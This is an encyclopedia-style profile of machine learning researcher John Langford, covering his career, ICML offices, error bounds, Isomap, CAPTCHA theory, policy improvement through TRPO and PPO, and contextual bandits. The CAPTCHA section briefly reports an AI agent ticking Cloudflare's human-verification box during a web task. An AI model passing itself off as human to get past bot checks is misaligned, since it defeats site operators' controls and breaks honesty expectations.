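# John Langford: from learning theory at Carnegie Mellon to Microsoft Research New York and his departure in 2026

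## Education, employers and offices in the field

John Langford (born 1975) is an American computer scientist who works on machine learning, in which programs learn tasks from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. He spent fourteen years at Microsoft in New York. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) announced on 6 November that he had left, about two months after the company moved his group out of its research arm. Older profiles and his own CV are out of date on this point.

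Microsoft Research credits him on his profile page with work on Isomap, a method for finding the few underlying dimensions in data that appear to have thousands, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. It also lists cover trees, a data structure for quickly finding the stored points nearest to a new one, and learning reductions, which turn a complex learning problem into simpler ones that existing algorithms can solve. He also worked on contextual bandits, problems in which an algorithm sees a situation, picks one action and learns only that action's reward, and he led the development of Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source machine learning system.

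Much of this belongs to learning theory, the mathematical study of when and how fast an algorithm can learn from data. The most familiar setting is supervised learning, in which the learner gets examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and has to predict the answers for new ones. Each label shows how every possible guess would have fared. In reinforcement learning, the learner gets no labels. It takes actions, receives rewards, and has to use only those rewards to find a good policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation. A news site that picks one story for each visitor is following a policy, and it cannot tell whether the visitor would have clicked on a different story. Langford has worked on both kinds of problem since graduate school.

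### From Caltech to New York

The posts and dates in this table come from Langford's CV, except for the degree years, which come from his Microsoft profile, and the end of the last job, which he announced on his blog.

| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | California Institute of Technology | Double bachelor's degree in physics and computer science |
| 2002 | Carnegie Mellon University | PhD under Avrim Blum |
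| June to August 2002 | University of Pennsylvania | Postdoc with Michael Kearns |
| September 2002 to August 2003 | IBM's Watson Research Center, Yorktown | Herman Goldstine Fellow |
| September 2003 to May 2006 | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTI-Chicago) | Research assistant professor |
| June 2006 to April 2012 | Yahoo Research, New York | Senior research scientist |
| May 2012 to 2026 | Microsoft, New York | Partner research manager (last title) |

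TTI-Chicago was his only faculty post, and it lasted less than three years. After leaving, he gave tutorials at the main conferences every year or two, and in 2017, while at Microsoft, he taught a class at Cornell Tech called Machine Learning the Future. From the age of 31 he did his research as a company employee, and he cared a good deal about whether his employer would use it.

### The founding of Microsoft Research New York

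Langford moved from Yahoo to Microsoft in 2012 along with other researchers. The head of Yahoo's research unit, Prabhakar Raghavan, had left for Google in March, ahead of a restructuring that cut 2,000 jobs across public relations, marketing and research, according to Daily Research News Online's *Microsoft Hires Yahoo! Researchers for New NYC Lab* (2012). Microsoft hired fourteen of the unit's former researchers and built a laboratory around them. Microsoft (2012) announced the lab on 2 May as an addition to its twelve existing labs on four continents, and it opened in Manhattan the next day. Jennifer Chayes, who had founded the company's New England lab in 2008, ran both labs.

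In *Microsoft Research Debuts N.Y.C. Lab*, Rob Knies introduced three of the newcomers, Langford, David Pennock and Duncan Watts, as founding members. Pennock, who worked between computer science and economics, became assistant managing director. Watts, a sociologist and pioneer of network science, had been a full professor at Columbia.

Chayes listed the lab's fifteen founding researchers by field. Only three worked on machine learning (Langford, Miroslav Dudík and Alekh Agarwal). Five worked on economics (Pennock, Sébastien Lahaie, Justin Rao, David Rothschild and Giro Cavallo), five on social science (Watts, Dan Goldstein, Sharad Goel, Sid Suri and Jake Hofman), and two on information retrieval, the science behind search engines (Fernando Diaz and Elad Yom-Tov). Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, whose work crossed machine learning and economics, joined in the autumn. If fourteen of the fifteen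 came from Yahoo, as the trade press count implies, the founding team was largely a single group that moved from Yahoo to Microsoft.

Langford told Knies that he chose Microsoft because it had decided quickly, had become more open and would support Vowpal Wabbit (which he had started at Yahoo), had a tradition of basic research, and offered collaborations that could yield both products and papers. He thought machine learning was "shifting from an academic discipline to an industrial tool", and that the change was producing new research problems somewhere between universities and industry. Microsoft's size also appealed to him, since one good result could be used in many parts of the company. In the first year he worked with the server software division and organised an internal machine learning class that, by Chayes's account, drew hundreds of people from product groups. When he left in 2026,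 one of his complaints was that there was no longer any way to get his research used.

### Collaborators and students

Langford rarely publishes alone, and his co-authors changed with his employers, though a few kept working with him throughout. During his Carnegie Mellon years he worked with Josh Tenenbaum and Vin de Silva on Isomap, with Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and Nicholas Hopper on CAPTCHA, and with Sham Kakade on reinforcement learning. He also wrote the cover tree paper with Kakade and Alina Beygelzimer. It appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2006 and won a Pat Goldberg best paper award.

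At Yahoo he worked with Tong Zhang on contextual bandits, and with Lihong Li, Wei Chu and Robert Schapire on applying them to news recommendation. In 2009 he worked with Kilian Weinberger, Alexander Smola and others on a hashing method that, according to his homepage, fits very large learning algorithms into a much smaller space.

Langford's longest partnerships came during his Microsoft years. Agarwal and Akshay Krishnamurthy have each written more than fifteen papers with him since 2015, most of them on exploration (trying actions that do not currently look best, to learn their rewards) and reinforcement learning. Hal Daumé III, Paul Mineiro, Dudík and Nan Jiang have also been regular co-authors. Outside his main research programme, he wrote a 2018 paper with Agarwal, Beygelzimer, Dudík and Hanna Wallach that applies learning reductions to fairness in classification, and in 2020 he and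 thirteen co-authors proposed a way to trace contacts by mobile phone while protecting users' privacy. In the last few years he has written with Alex Lamb, Manan Tomar, Riashat Islam and Kwangjun Ahn, among others, on latent states (compact summaries of the past that suffice to predict what comes next) and on transformers, the neural network design behind today's large language models.

His CV also lists 53 people under "Mentoring" and marks the 21 whose joint work with him went into their theses. Few of them can have been his own doctoral students, since he held a faculty post only briefly. The list includes von Ahn, who later co-founded the language-learning company Duolingo; Kakade (now at Harvard); Nina Balcan and Ruslan Salakhutdinov (both at Carnegie Mellon); Adam Kalai (OpenAI); and Vandi Verma, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Langford writes there that he also tries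 to learn something from each of them.

### The blog hunch.net and the ICML offices

Since at least 2005 Langford has been the main writer of the blog hunch.net, titled *Machine Learning (Theory)*. Despite its title, by November 2026 the blog had 95 posts in its conferences category and only six under exploration, the subject of much of his own research. Other people also post there, often to explain a decision about ICML. Langford has used the blog to argue publicly about how the field should run its conferences and judge its papers, and for much of that time he was in a position to act on those arguments.

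In 2012 Langford and Joelle Pineau of McGill University were the program chairs of ICML, one of the field's main conferences. Program chairs are in charge of choosing the papers, which gives them real power over careers, because a conference paper in most of computer science counts roughly as much as a journal article does in other fields. Langford and Pineau had recruited enough reviewers for about 700 papers but received 890, 50% more than in a normal year.

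They mainly wanted to prevent any single person from getting a good paper rejected. Langford had seen the method of choosing reviewers badly bias a decision, and had seen an area chair (a senior reviewer who oversees a batch of papers) get a paper rejected out of unjustified dislike. So they drew each paper's three reviewers from different sources. Software chose the first, using reviewers' publications and stated preferences, and two area chairs each chose one of the others. If the reviewers disagreed, each area chair independently wrote a recommendation, and if the area chairs disagreed, the program chairs intervened. Authors could answer the reviews and upload a corrected paper.

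The chairs accepted 243 papers, or 27 per cent, and published far more about the process than conferences usually do. Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 4. The average standard deviation of a paper's scores fell from 0.64 to 0.51 after authors replied and reviewers talked, so opinions converged. One participant pointed out that reviewers had mostly waited for the authors' replies before talking to each other, which makes it hard to tell how much the replies and the discussion each contributed. The chairs accepted papers with an average score above 3.1 and rejected those below 2.2, but they accepted 48 per cent of those that averaged 2.67. The result for those papers was close to a coin toss, even though the organisers had worked hard to reduce the role of chance. Langford concluded that a conference should not reject so many papers that controversial ones have no chance, because those are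 sometimes the most interesting in the long run.

In *Representative Reviewing*, Langford thought a large conference needed general principles for reviewing. Researchers argue about reviewing when their own paper has been rejected, or at most about what counts as a good paper in their area. In his view, reviewing exists because nobody can read everything, a problem that growth makes worse every year. In *When the bubble bursts…*, a 2018 post, he noted that submissions to NIPS, ICML's larger sister conference, had risen 50 per cent in a year to about 4,800, and described the review process as "creaking".

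He also saw this growth as general chair of ICML 2016 in New York, a job he called light in work but heavy in responsibilities. In *ICML 2016 in NYC and KDD Cup 2016* he guessed that the conference would need room for at least 3,000 people, and he suggested a system for finding roommates because New York hotels were expensive. *ICML 2016 videos and statistics* puts attendance at 3,103, with 47 per cent from industry and 46 per cent from universities. That split bears out what he had said in 2012 about where the field was heading.

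Langford next became president of the board that oversees ICML. By his account, he was president-elect in 2017, a two-year post with few duties, and he used it to plan a record of which reviewers were reliable. He had never forgotten how many reviews were missing the day after the 2012 deadline. ICML would save the list of who was reviewing which paper just after assignment, compare it with the reviews that had arrived by the deadline, delete the paper numbers, and keep only each reviewer's count of finished and unfinished reviews. Reviewers who took on a late emergency paper, or returned an unsuitable one early, would not be penalized. Later program chairs could not use the record to work out who had reviewed a given paper. He left out any rating of review quality because he thought people would disagree too much about it.

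Accounts of when he was president differ. Langford's CV gives 2020 to 2022, with the title "Pandemic President", while other accounts give 2019 to 2021. ICML's lists of officers mostly settle the question. ICML listed Pineau as president and Langford as president-elect in 2019, then Langford as president in 2020 and 2021. It listed Francis Bach as president in 2022, although "President" still appears beside Langford's name further down the same page, presumably a leftover. That makes two board years, and the 2022 on his CV is best read as the year of the handover. His CV also has him as treasurer from 2022, but ICML's board list has Eric Xing in that role for that year, so the CV is the only source for the claim.

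In late February 2020, when most of the known cases of COVID-19 were still in China, Langford used *Coronavirus and Machine Learning Conferences* to urge organisers to plan for the worst. Italy had just locked down towns a few hundred miles from Vienna, where ICML was due to meet that July. He listed four purposes of a conference: distilling knowledge, passing it on, meeting people, and finding a job or an employee. Reviewers already did the first from home, and he considered how much of the rest could be done remotely. He thought the planning would be useful however the virus spread, because people were already calling for less travel.

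About a month later he co-signed the letter moving all of ICML online, along with the general chair, David Blei, and the program chairs, Daumé and Aarti Singh. They delayed decisions on papers by about a month, to 1 June, to give reviewers and authors time to rearrange their lives. Because the delay would have kept authors from submitting rejected papers to another conference in time, they also let authors submit elsewhere while waiting, if the other conference's deadline fell after 9 May and its organisers agreed. Speakers would record their talks and answer questions live, and fees would drop substantially.

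The organisers tested changes to reviewing that year too. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process* describes one trial in which prospective reviewers first wrote reviews in a separate practice round, on papers that authors had volunteered. This brought new reviewers into the conference, and the people who ran the trial wanted to repeat it on a larger scale. The trial took place during Langford's tenure, though nothing suggests that he designed it.

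He also wrote on the blog about ICML's governance. When the society behind the conference rewrote its bylaws, he thought the open election of board members was the part most worth keeping, and the new version kept it. Before the 2014 meeting in Beijing, he proposed an annual survey of participants. He argued that each new pair of program chairs arrives with ideas for better reviewing, and that the next pair forgets nearly all of them, including the ones that worked. Chairs are too busy to run surveys, so he wanted to give the job to someone who stays for several years, at a cost of less than a dollar per participant.

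Many of the people who have run ICML since then come from his circle. Salakhutdinov was a program chair in 2019 and Daumé in 2020. Balcan was general chair in 2021, and Weinberger became president-elect in 2022. Zhang was general chair of the 2026 conference, and Dudík and Agarwal were among its program chairs.

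## Doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon: error bounds, Isomap, CAPTCHA and policy improvement

Langford's thesis was about how far one can trust a program that has learned from data. He did his other main work of those years with collaborators. According to his CV, Vin de Silva, Luis von Ahn, Nicholas Hopper and Sham Kakade all included work they did with him in their own theses.

### Tight error bounds

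Langford's thesis, *Quantitatively Tight Sample Complexity Bounds*, is a collection of error bounds. An error bound is a guarantee, holding with a stated probability, on how often a learned predictor will be wrong on new data. Much of learning theory studies when learning is possible at all. In what looks like an early draft, Langford instead asked a more modest question, "Have we learned?", which he could answer without assuming anything about the learning algorithm. Someone using the bounds has to assume that the examples come independently from a single unchanging source, but can check everything else.

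Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, makes no mistakes on 100 test cases that were not used in training. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{100}$, which is just under 5 per cent when $p$ is 3 per cent. So, with 95 per cent confidence, the true error rate is at most $1-0.05^{1/100}$, or about 3 per cent. When the classifier does make some mistakes, the same reasoning works with the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of errors.

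This is the test-set bound, and statisticians have known the idea behind it since the 1930s. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, urged researchers to use it instead of their usual rule, which treats the errors as if they followed a bell curve and extends two standard deviations either side of the measured error rate. When a classifier makes no errors on the test, the usual rule gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the true error rate is exactly zero. For 38 errors in 100 test cases, the exact calculation used in the test-set bound puts the true error rate between 30 and 47 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence.

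Examples held out for a test set can't be used for training, and for some problems they would make the difference between guessing and perfect prediction. Training-set bounds use every example both to choose the classifier and to judge it. However, if a learner tries a thousand useless classifiers, a few will do well on the training data by luck. The Occam's razor bound, which Langford took from earlier work and sharpened, accounts for this. Before seeing any data, the user divides a total weight of 1 among all the classifiers that the learner might pick. A classifier $c$ with weight $P(c)$ then gets the test-set bound with a failure probability of $\delta P(c)$ instead of $\delta$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so the guarantee covers whichever classifier the learner chooses.

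If one of 1,000 equally weighted classifiers gets all 100 training examples right, the bound on its error is $1-(0.05/1000)^{1/100}$, or about 9.4 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for a single classifier. With a million classifiers, the bound rises by only another six points, to about 15.5 per cent.

The weights can also depend on length. A classifier that takes $b$ bits to write down gets a weight of $2^{-b}$, so a learner that finds a short rule gets a better guarantee. In the microchoice bounds, which Langford developed with his adviser, the description is a record of the choices the algorithm made. On a set of standard problems these bounds always gave a usable number, and on some of the smaller datasets they beat holding out a fifth of the data for testing. Langford and McAllester's *Computable Shell Decomposition Bounds* also tightened the guarantee, by using how training errors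 are spread over all the available classifiers.

Neural networks need something else. Their weights lie on a continuous scale, so any single setting normally has a prior weight of zero and the Occam bound comes out at 100 per cent error, which is true of everything. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. David McAllester's PAC-Bayes bound gets round the problem by judging a whole range of classifiers together. The user fixes a distribution $P$ over classifiers in advance, the learner picks another distribution $Q$ after seeing the data, and a fresh random draw from $Q$ makes each prediction. In Langford's version, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

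$$\mathrm{KL}_+(\hat{Q}_S\,\|\,Q_D)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $\hat{Q}_S$ is the average error on them and $Q_D$ is the average true error. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and the plus sign means that the left side is zero unless the true error is larger than the training error. The guarantee is weak if the learner has to pick out a few exact settings, because $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is then large, and much stronger if a wide range of settings works about equally well.

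In 2001 Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, tried this on small neural networks. They trained a network with two hidden units, then measured how much random noise they could add to each weight before accuracy on the training data fell by a fixed amount. The more a weight mattered, the less noise it could take. Adding noise to all the weights at once reduced accuracy too much, so they scaled the noise down by a common factor until accuracy fell by only the intended amount. The bound they then calculated applies to the noisy network but not to the original, which explains the "not" in the title.

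They used 100 training examples of an artificial problem, in which only one of 25 inputs carried any information, and 200 from a standard census dataset. Their bounds were two to three orders of magnitude below the best existing one, which was vacuous with so little data. The noise raised the true error on the census data by only about half a percentage point. The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain, because they had to guess a constant in the existing bound and their own could not exceed 100 per cent by construction. The more solid result is that their bound was informative with only 100 examples. It was only a rough guide to when to stop training. It reached its minimum after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both problems, while the true error was lowest at about 6,000 on one and 18,000 on the other.

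In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy returned to the idea. They chose the distribution that made the bound as small as possible, and got informative guarantees for networks with millions of weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) extends this work to large language models such as LLaMA 2. Most of the guarantees still cover a randomised or compressed network rather than the one people actually use, a limitation that dates back to 2001. *Requential Coding* (2026) gives bounds that improve as language models get larger, with the amount of data held fixed, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) deals with models that grade other models' answers. Langford's CV describes the work that grew out of his thesis as "a small program of work by others", which is now too modest. For everyday evaluation, a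 test set is still simpler when there is enough data to set some aside.

### Isomap

The Isomap paper appeared in *Science* in 2000. A 64-by-64-pixel photograph is a list of 4,096 numbers, but if a set of photographs shows one face turning from side to side and up and down under a moving lamp, three numbers are enough to describe each picture.

Finding those few numbers is hard when the data lie on a curved surface, because the straight-line distance between two points can be much shorter than the distance along the surface. On a rolled-up sheet of paper, for example, two points on neighbouring layers are close together in space but far apart along the paper. Isomap first links each point to its nearest neighbours, since straight-line distances are still reliable over short distances. It then finds the shortest route through these links between every pair of points and uses its length as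 the distance along the surface. Last, it unrolls the sheet by placing the points on a low-dimensional map where the straight-line distances match the route lengths as closely as possible.

Isomap provably recovers the right map if the surface can lie flat without stretching and the points cover it densely enough. Its weakness is the choice of neighbours. A single link between two layers of the surface creates a shortcut that can distort many routes at once, while too few links leave the graph in pieces. Unlike the thesis results, Isomap does not provide a bound on how far off its answer might be.

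### CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a test that a computer can generate and grade but cannot pass, while most people can. Langford and his co-authors presented the theory in 2003 at Eurocrypt, a cryptography conference, using the same kind of argument that cryptographers use. Cryptographers can show that anyone able to break certain ciphers could also factor large numbers. Nobody has proved that this factoring is hard, so they rely on the long record of failed attempts.

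The CAPTCHA team used an unsolved AI problem, such as reading badly distorted text, where cryptography uses factoring. Under their formal definition, a stated share of people must pass the test at a stated rate, and anyone with a program that passes too often must be able to turn it into a program that solves the AI problem. The test therefore either keeps programs out or, if someone breaks it, leads to progress in AI. Langford still gives both purposes on his home page.

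AI has since beaten many CAPTCHAs. By 2014 Google's software could read the hardest distorted-text puzzles with 99.8 per cent accuracy, and in 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich used AI to solve all the picture puzzles they tried in Google's reCAPTCHA v2. In July 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, while carrying out a task on the web, ticked the box that the internet company Cloudflare uses to check that visitors are human.

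The first two cases fit the 2003 argument well, since reading warped letters and recognising objects in photographs were real problems in computer vision. The checkbox fits less well because such tests depend largely on signals from the visitor's browser, so an attacker can get past one without solving any AI problem. Attackers have also paid people for years to solve puzzles in bulk, which doesn't solve an AI problem either. The argument also requires new problems that most people can solve in seconds and programs cannot, and the supply of these has been shrinking.

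### Policy improvement with Sham Kakade

In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Kakade, then at University College London, and Langford sought a guarantee for reinforcement learning after a realistic amount of work, roughly what the thesis offered for classifiers. The standard way to improve a policy was to estimate how much reward each action would lead to in each state, then switch to the action with the highest estimate in every state. With perfect estimates, this greedy update never makes the policy worse.

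When the estimates are imperfect, a new policy can be worse than the old one, because actions also determine which states come next. Suppose the new policy is better in 99 states and worse in one. If its choices in the 99 keep leading to the bad one, it will do worse overall, even though it looked better on the states that the old policy usually visited. The known guarantee allowed a loss of up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error in the estimates. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 1.98, although a policy's value on this scale can only range from 0 to 1 if rewards do.

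The main alternative was the policy gradient, which adjusts the policy a little at a time in the direction that raises reward. Kakade and Langford showed how it could stall when the policy explores too little. They described a row of 50 states in which two actions lead back and one leads towards the goal. A policy that acts at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, and until it does, the estimated gradient is zero.

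Their analysis rests on what researchers now call the performance difference lemma. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is how much better it is to take action $a$ in state $s$, and follow policy $\pi$ afterwards, than to follow $\pi$ from the start. For any two policies,

$$\eta(\tilde{\pi})-\eta(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\tilde{\pi}},\;a\sim\tilde{\pi}}\left[A_\pi(s,a)\right]$$

where $\eta$ is a policy's expected discounted reward and $d_{\tilde{\pi}}$ describes how often the new policy visits each state. The gain from switching is the old policy's advantages, collected along the new policy's path. To prove it, one adds and subtracts the old policy's value at every step, and nearly everything cancels. The formula also makes the difficulty plain, since the average runs over the new policy's states while the data come from the old policy's.

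Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, keeps the two sets of states close by changing the policy only slightly:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\,|\,s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\,|\,s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a\,|\,s)$$

At each step the agent follows the old policy $\pi$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and the greedy candidate $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$. The chance of going $t$ steps without a single action from the candidate is $(1-\alpha)^t$, and until that first action the agent meets states exactly as often as it would have under the old policy. Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the candidate's average advantage over the states the old policy visits, and $\varepsilon$ the size of its largest expected advantage, positive or negative, in any one state. Then

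$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})-\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

For small $\alpha$, the gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the penalty to $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step always improves the policy if $\mathbb{A}$ is positive. The candidate policy only has to be better on average, which is far easier to achieve than being better in every state.

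If $R$ is the largest possible reward, setting $\alpha=(1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ guarantees a gain of at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. Performance cannot rise above $R$, so the algorithm has to stop. With high probability it stops within $72R^2/\tau^2$ rounds, where $\tau$ is how far each candidate may fall short of the best one available. That limit does not depend on the number of states, but the steps are tiny. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\mathbb{A}=0.1$, the recommended $\alpha$ is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

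The final policy is close to optimal only if training covered the states that an optimal policy would visit, so Kakade and Langford assumed that they could restart the agent from a wide spread of states. That is easy in a simulator and often impossible elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, Langford's list of such results, classes the paper as a way of turning reinforcement learning into regression (predicting numbers from examples), given an oracle for the optimal policy's states, which is a strong assumption.

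### From TRPO to language models

Thirteen years later Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, built on this analysis and credited Kakade and Langford for the identity, the mixture update and the lower bound. They considered mixtures too unwieldy for practical use, so their main theorem extends the bound to any new policy by replacing $\alpha$ with the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The bound still justified only very small steps, so their practical algorithm, TRPO, limits how far the policy may move on average and looks for the best update within that limit. This gives up the strict guarantee, but TRPO still worked well in experiments. Simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk, and the same method learned to play Atari games from the screen image.

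In 2017 Schulman and others at OpenAI replaced TRPO's constraint with a simpler mechanism in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, groups the two as trust region methods. PPO compares each action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. Once that ratio has moved outside a narrow band, commonly 20 per cent either way, in the direction that improves the score, moving it further does not raise the score. PPO thus builds on the 2002 paper through TRPO, keeping the small steps but not the proof.

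OpenAI then used PPO to train language models on human feedback, most famously InstructGPT in 2022, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and PPO adjusted the first model to score well with the second. Since then developers have relied more on rewards that software can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. PPO is still in use, along with related methods such as GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which keeps the clipping but drops the separate network that estimates values. Langford's student work on policy improvement and his student work on error bounds both now apply to this kind of training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses PAC-Bayes bounds to guarantee how well the trained model will do on new problems.

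The 2002 guarantee does not carry over easily to language models. A model's answer is a sequence of actions, one for each token (a word or part of one), and developers usually do not discount later tokens, which means $\gamma=1$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is then infinite, so *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rederives the identity and the bound for answers of limited length.

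The classical bound is too loose to be useful for long answers. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated it for an answer of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 between the old and new models at each token. The possible error was 1,677, when the largest possible reward was 1. Their own bounds reduce it to 8.2, or 4.1 with more information about how the models differ, but these are still too large to guarantee anything at these settings. The two models would have to be closer for the bounds to be useful. PPO's clipping cannot ensure that, because it works on one token at a time and leaves large disagreements in place, so Li and colleagues discard an entire answer from training if the models disagree too much on any single token.

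## Contextual bandits and Vowpal Wabbit, from Yahoo to Microsoft

In reinforcement learning, an action can change the situations that come later, which made Kakade and Langford's problem hard. A website choosing an advertisement can mostly ignore this, because the ad one visitor sees hardly affects who visits next. Langford took up this simpler case at Yahoo and continued at Microsoft, where the work led to a commercial product.

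### Contextual bandits and Epoch-Greedy

The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In the classic bandit problem, a gambler must find out which of several machines pays best while losing as little as possible. Langford and Zhang studied a version in which the player gets some information before each choice, such as the web page on which an ad will appear, in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Multi-armed Bandits with Side Information* (2007). Others had already worked on this version under names like "associative reinforcement learning". The paper's title in the proceedings uses "side information", but its own title page uses "contextual", and Langford and his Yahoo colleagues cited it in 2010 for the term "contextual bandit".

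The formal model assumes a fixed but unknown distribution over tuples $(x, r_1, \ldots, r_k)$, where $x$ is the context and $r_a$, between 0 and 1, is the reward for action $a$. In each round, a tuple is drawn from this distribution. The learner sees $x$, picks an action $a$, and then sees only $r_a$, whereas a supervised learner would see all $k$ rewards.

The learner competes with the best policy in a set $H$ of $m$ policies. Its regret after $T$ rounds is the reward it missed by not using that policy from the start:

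$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_{h\in H}\,T\,R(h)-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}\right]$$

where $R(h)$ is the average reward of policy $h$.

Epoch-Greedy takes a single random action, finds the policy that scores best on all the random actions so far, and follows that policy for a longer stretch before the next random action. To score a policy, it counts the reward from a random action only if the policy would have picked the same action, and multiplies that reward by $k$, the number of available actions. With five actions, a random choice matches the policy one time in five, so multiplying by five makes the score right on average. Finding the best-scoring policy is then an ordinary supervised learning problem. Epoch-Greedy never learns from the rounds between random actions, because they contain only actions chosen by its current policy.

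The regret bound comes from balancing two costs. Each of $n$ random actions can lose up to 1. After them, the chosen policy may still fall short of the best one by about $\sqrt{k\ln m/n}$ in every round. The total, $n+T\sqrt{k\ln m/n}$, is smallest when $n$ is about $T^{2/3}(k\ln m)^{1/3}$, which gives

$$\text{Regret}(T)=O\left(T^{2/3}(k\ln m)^{1/3}\right)$$

Halving the average regret per round therefore takes eight times as many rounds. Going from a thousand to a million policies doubles $\ln m$ but raises the bound by only 26 per cent. The algorithm doesn't require $T$ in advance.

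An older algorithm, Exp4, has a better regret bound, which grows with $\sqrt{T}$, and does not assume a fixed distribution. But its computation grows with the number of policies, so it can't handle a set as large as all decision trees of a certain size. Langford and Zhang accepted more regret in exchange for an algorithm that could use any standard supervised learner.

### The Yahoo front page

Yahoo's front page had a panel, the Today Module, that highlighted one of four articles from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), Li, Chu, Langford and Schapire tested whether choosing the highlighted article separately for each visitor would bring more clicks. The paper won a best paper award at that year's World Wide Web conference.

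Their algorithm, LinUCB, assumes that an article's expected click rate is a linear function of the features in $x_{t,a}$. For each visit $t$ it picks

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\left(x_{t,a}^{\top}\hat{\theta}_a+\alpha\sqrt{x_{t,a}^{\top}A_a^{-1}x_{t,a}}\right),\qquad A_a=D_a^{\top}D_a+I$$

The first term is the predicted click rate, with weights $\hat{\theta}_a$ fitted to the visitors who have already seen article $a$. The matrix $D_a$ has one row of features for each of those visitors, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The second term, scaled by the constant $\alpha$, measures uncertainty and is large when few similar visitors have seen the article. If every visitor had a single feature equal to 1, this term would be $\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ showings, so $\alpha/2$ after three and $\alpha/10$ after 99. LinUCB therefore tries a new article on each kind of visitor and stops showing it to the kinds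 who don't click.

The team could test LinUCB without putting it on the live site because Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to a slice of its visitors in May 2009. They went through the log one visit at a time. If LinUCB picked the article that the visitor had seen, they counted the visit and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise, they skipped it. With 20 articles in the pool, this would keep about one visit in 20. They tuned each algorithm on 4.7 million events from 1 May and compared the algorithms on about 36 million from the following week, although the figure in the abstract is "over 33 million".

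The baseline was $\epsilon$-greedy, which shows a random article on a fixed share of visits and otherwise shows the article with the highest click rate so far, regardless of the visitor. The table gives click rates relative to random choice, on traffic where each algorithm showed the article with the highest estimated click rate. The percentages are gains over the baseline.

| Algorithm | Uses visitor features | All data | 1% of data |
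|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$-greedy (baseline) | No | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| $\epsilon$-greedy, separate model per article | Yes | 1.769 (+10.8%) | 1.262 (+2.3%) |
| LinUCB, separate model per article | Yes | 1.795 (+12.5%) | 1.382 (+12.0%) |
| LinUCB, partly shared model | Yes | 1.730 (+8.4%) | 1.482 (+20.1%) |

Most of the headline 12.5 per cent gain came from using the features at all, since $\epsilon$-greedy gained 10.8 per cent with the same ones. LinUCB's exploration method mattered much more when data were scarce, especially if data on one article also informed its estimates for others.

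The replay gives an unbiased estimate only if visits are independent draws from one distribution, but readers' interests shift with the news. It also could not show how people would react to weeks of personalised choices. The comparison covered one week, one position on the page and one run per algorithm, and did not include the editors' choice of lead article. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) follows up on the testing method, again using randomly served Yahoo articles.

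### Off-policy evaluation

Replay is one kind of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well a policy would do from data logged while another policy was in use. The most common method, inverse propensity scoring, also works when the site chose some actions more often than others, provided that it recorded the probabilities. For $n$ logged visits, the estimate for policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat{V}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{r_t\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}}{p_t}$$

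where $p_t$ is the probability with which the site chose the action it took, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if $\pi$ would have taken the same action and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a site shows article B with probability 0.2, and on 1,000 visits B appears 200 times and gets 20 clicks. Each click counts as $1/0.2=5$, so the estimated click rate if the site always showed B is $100/1000$, or 10 per cent. Dividing 20 by 200 gives the same answer here, because every visitor had the same chance of seeing B.

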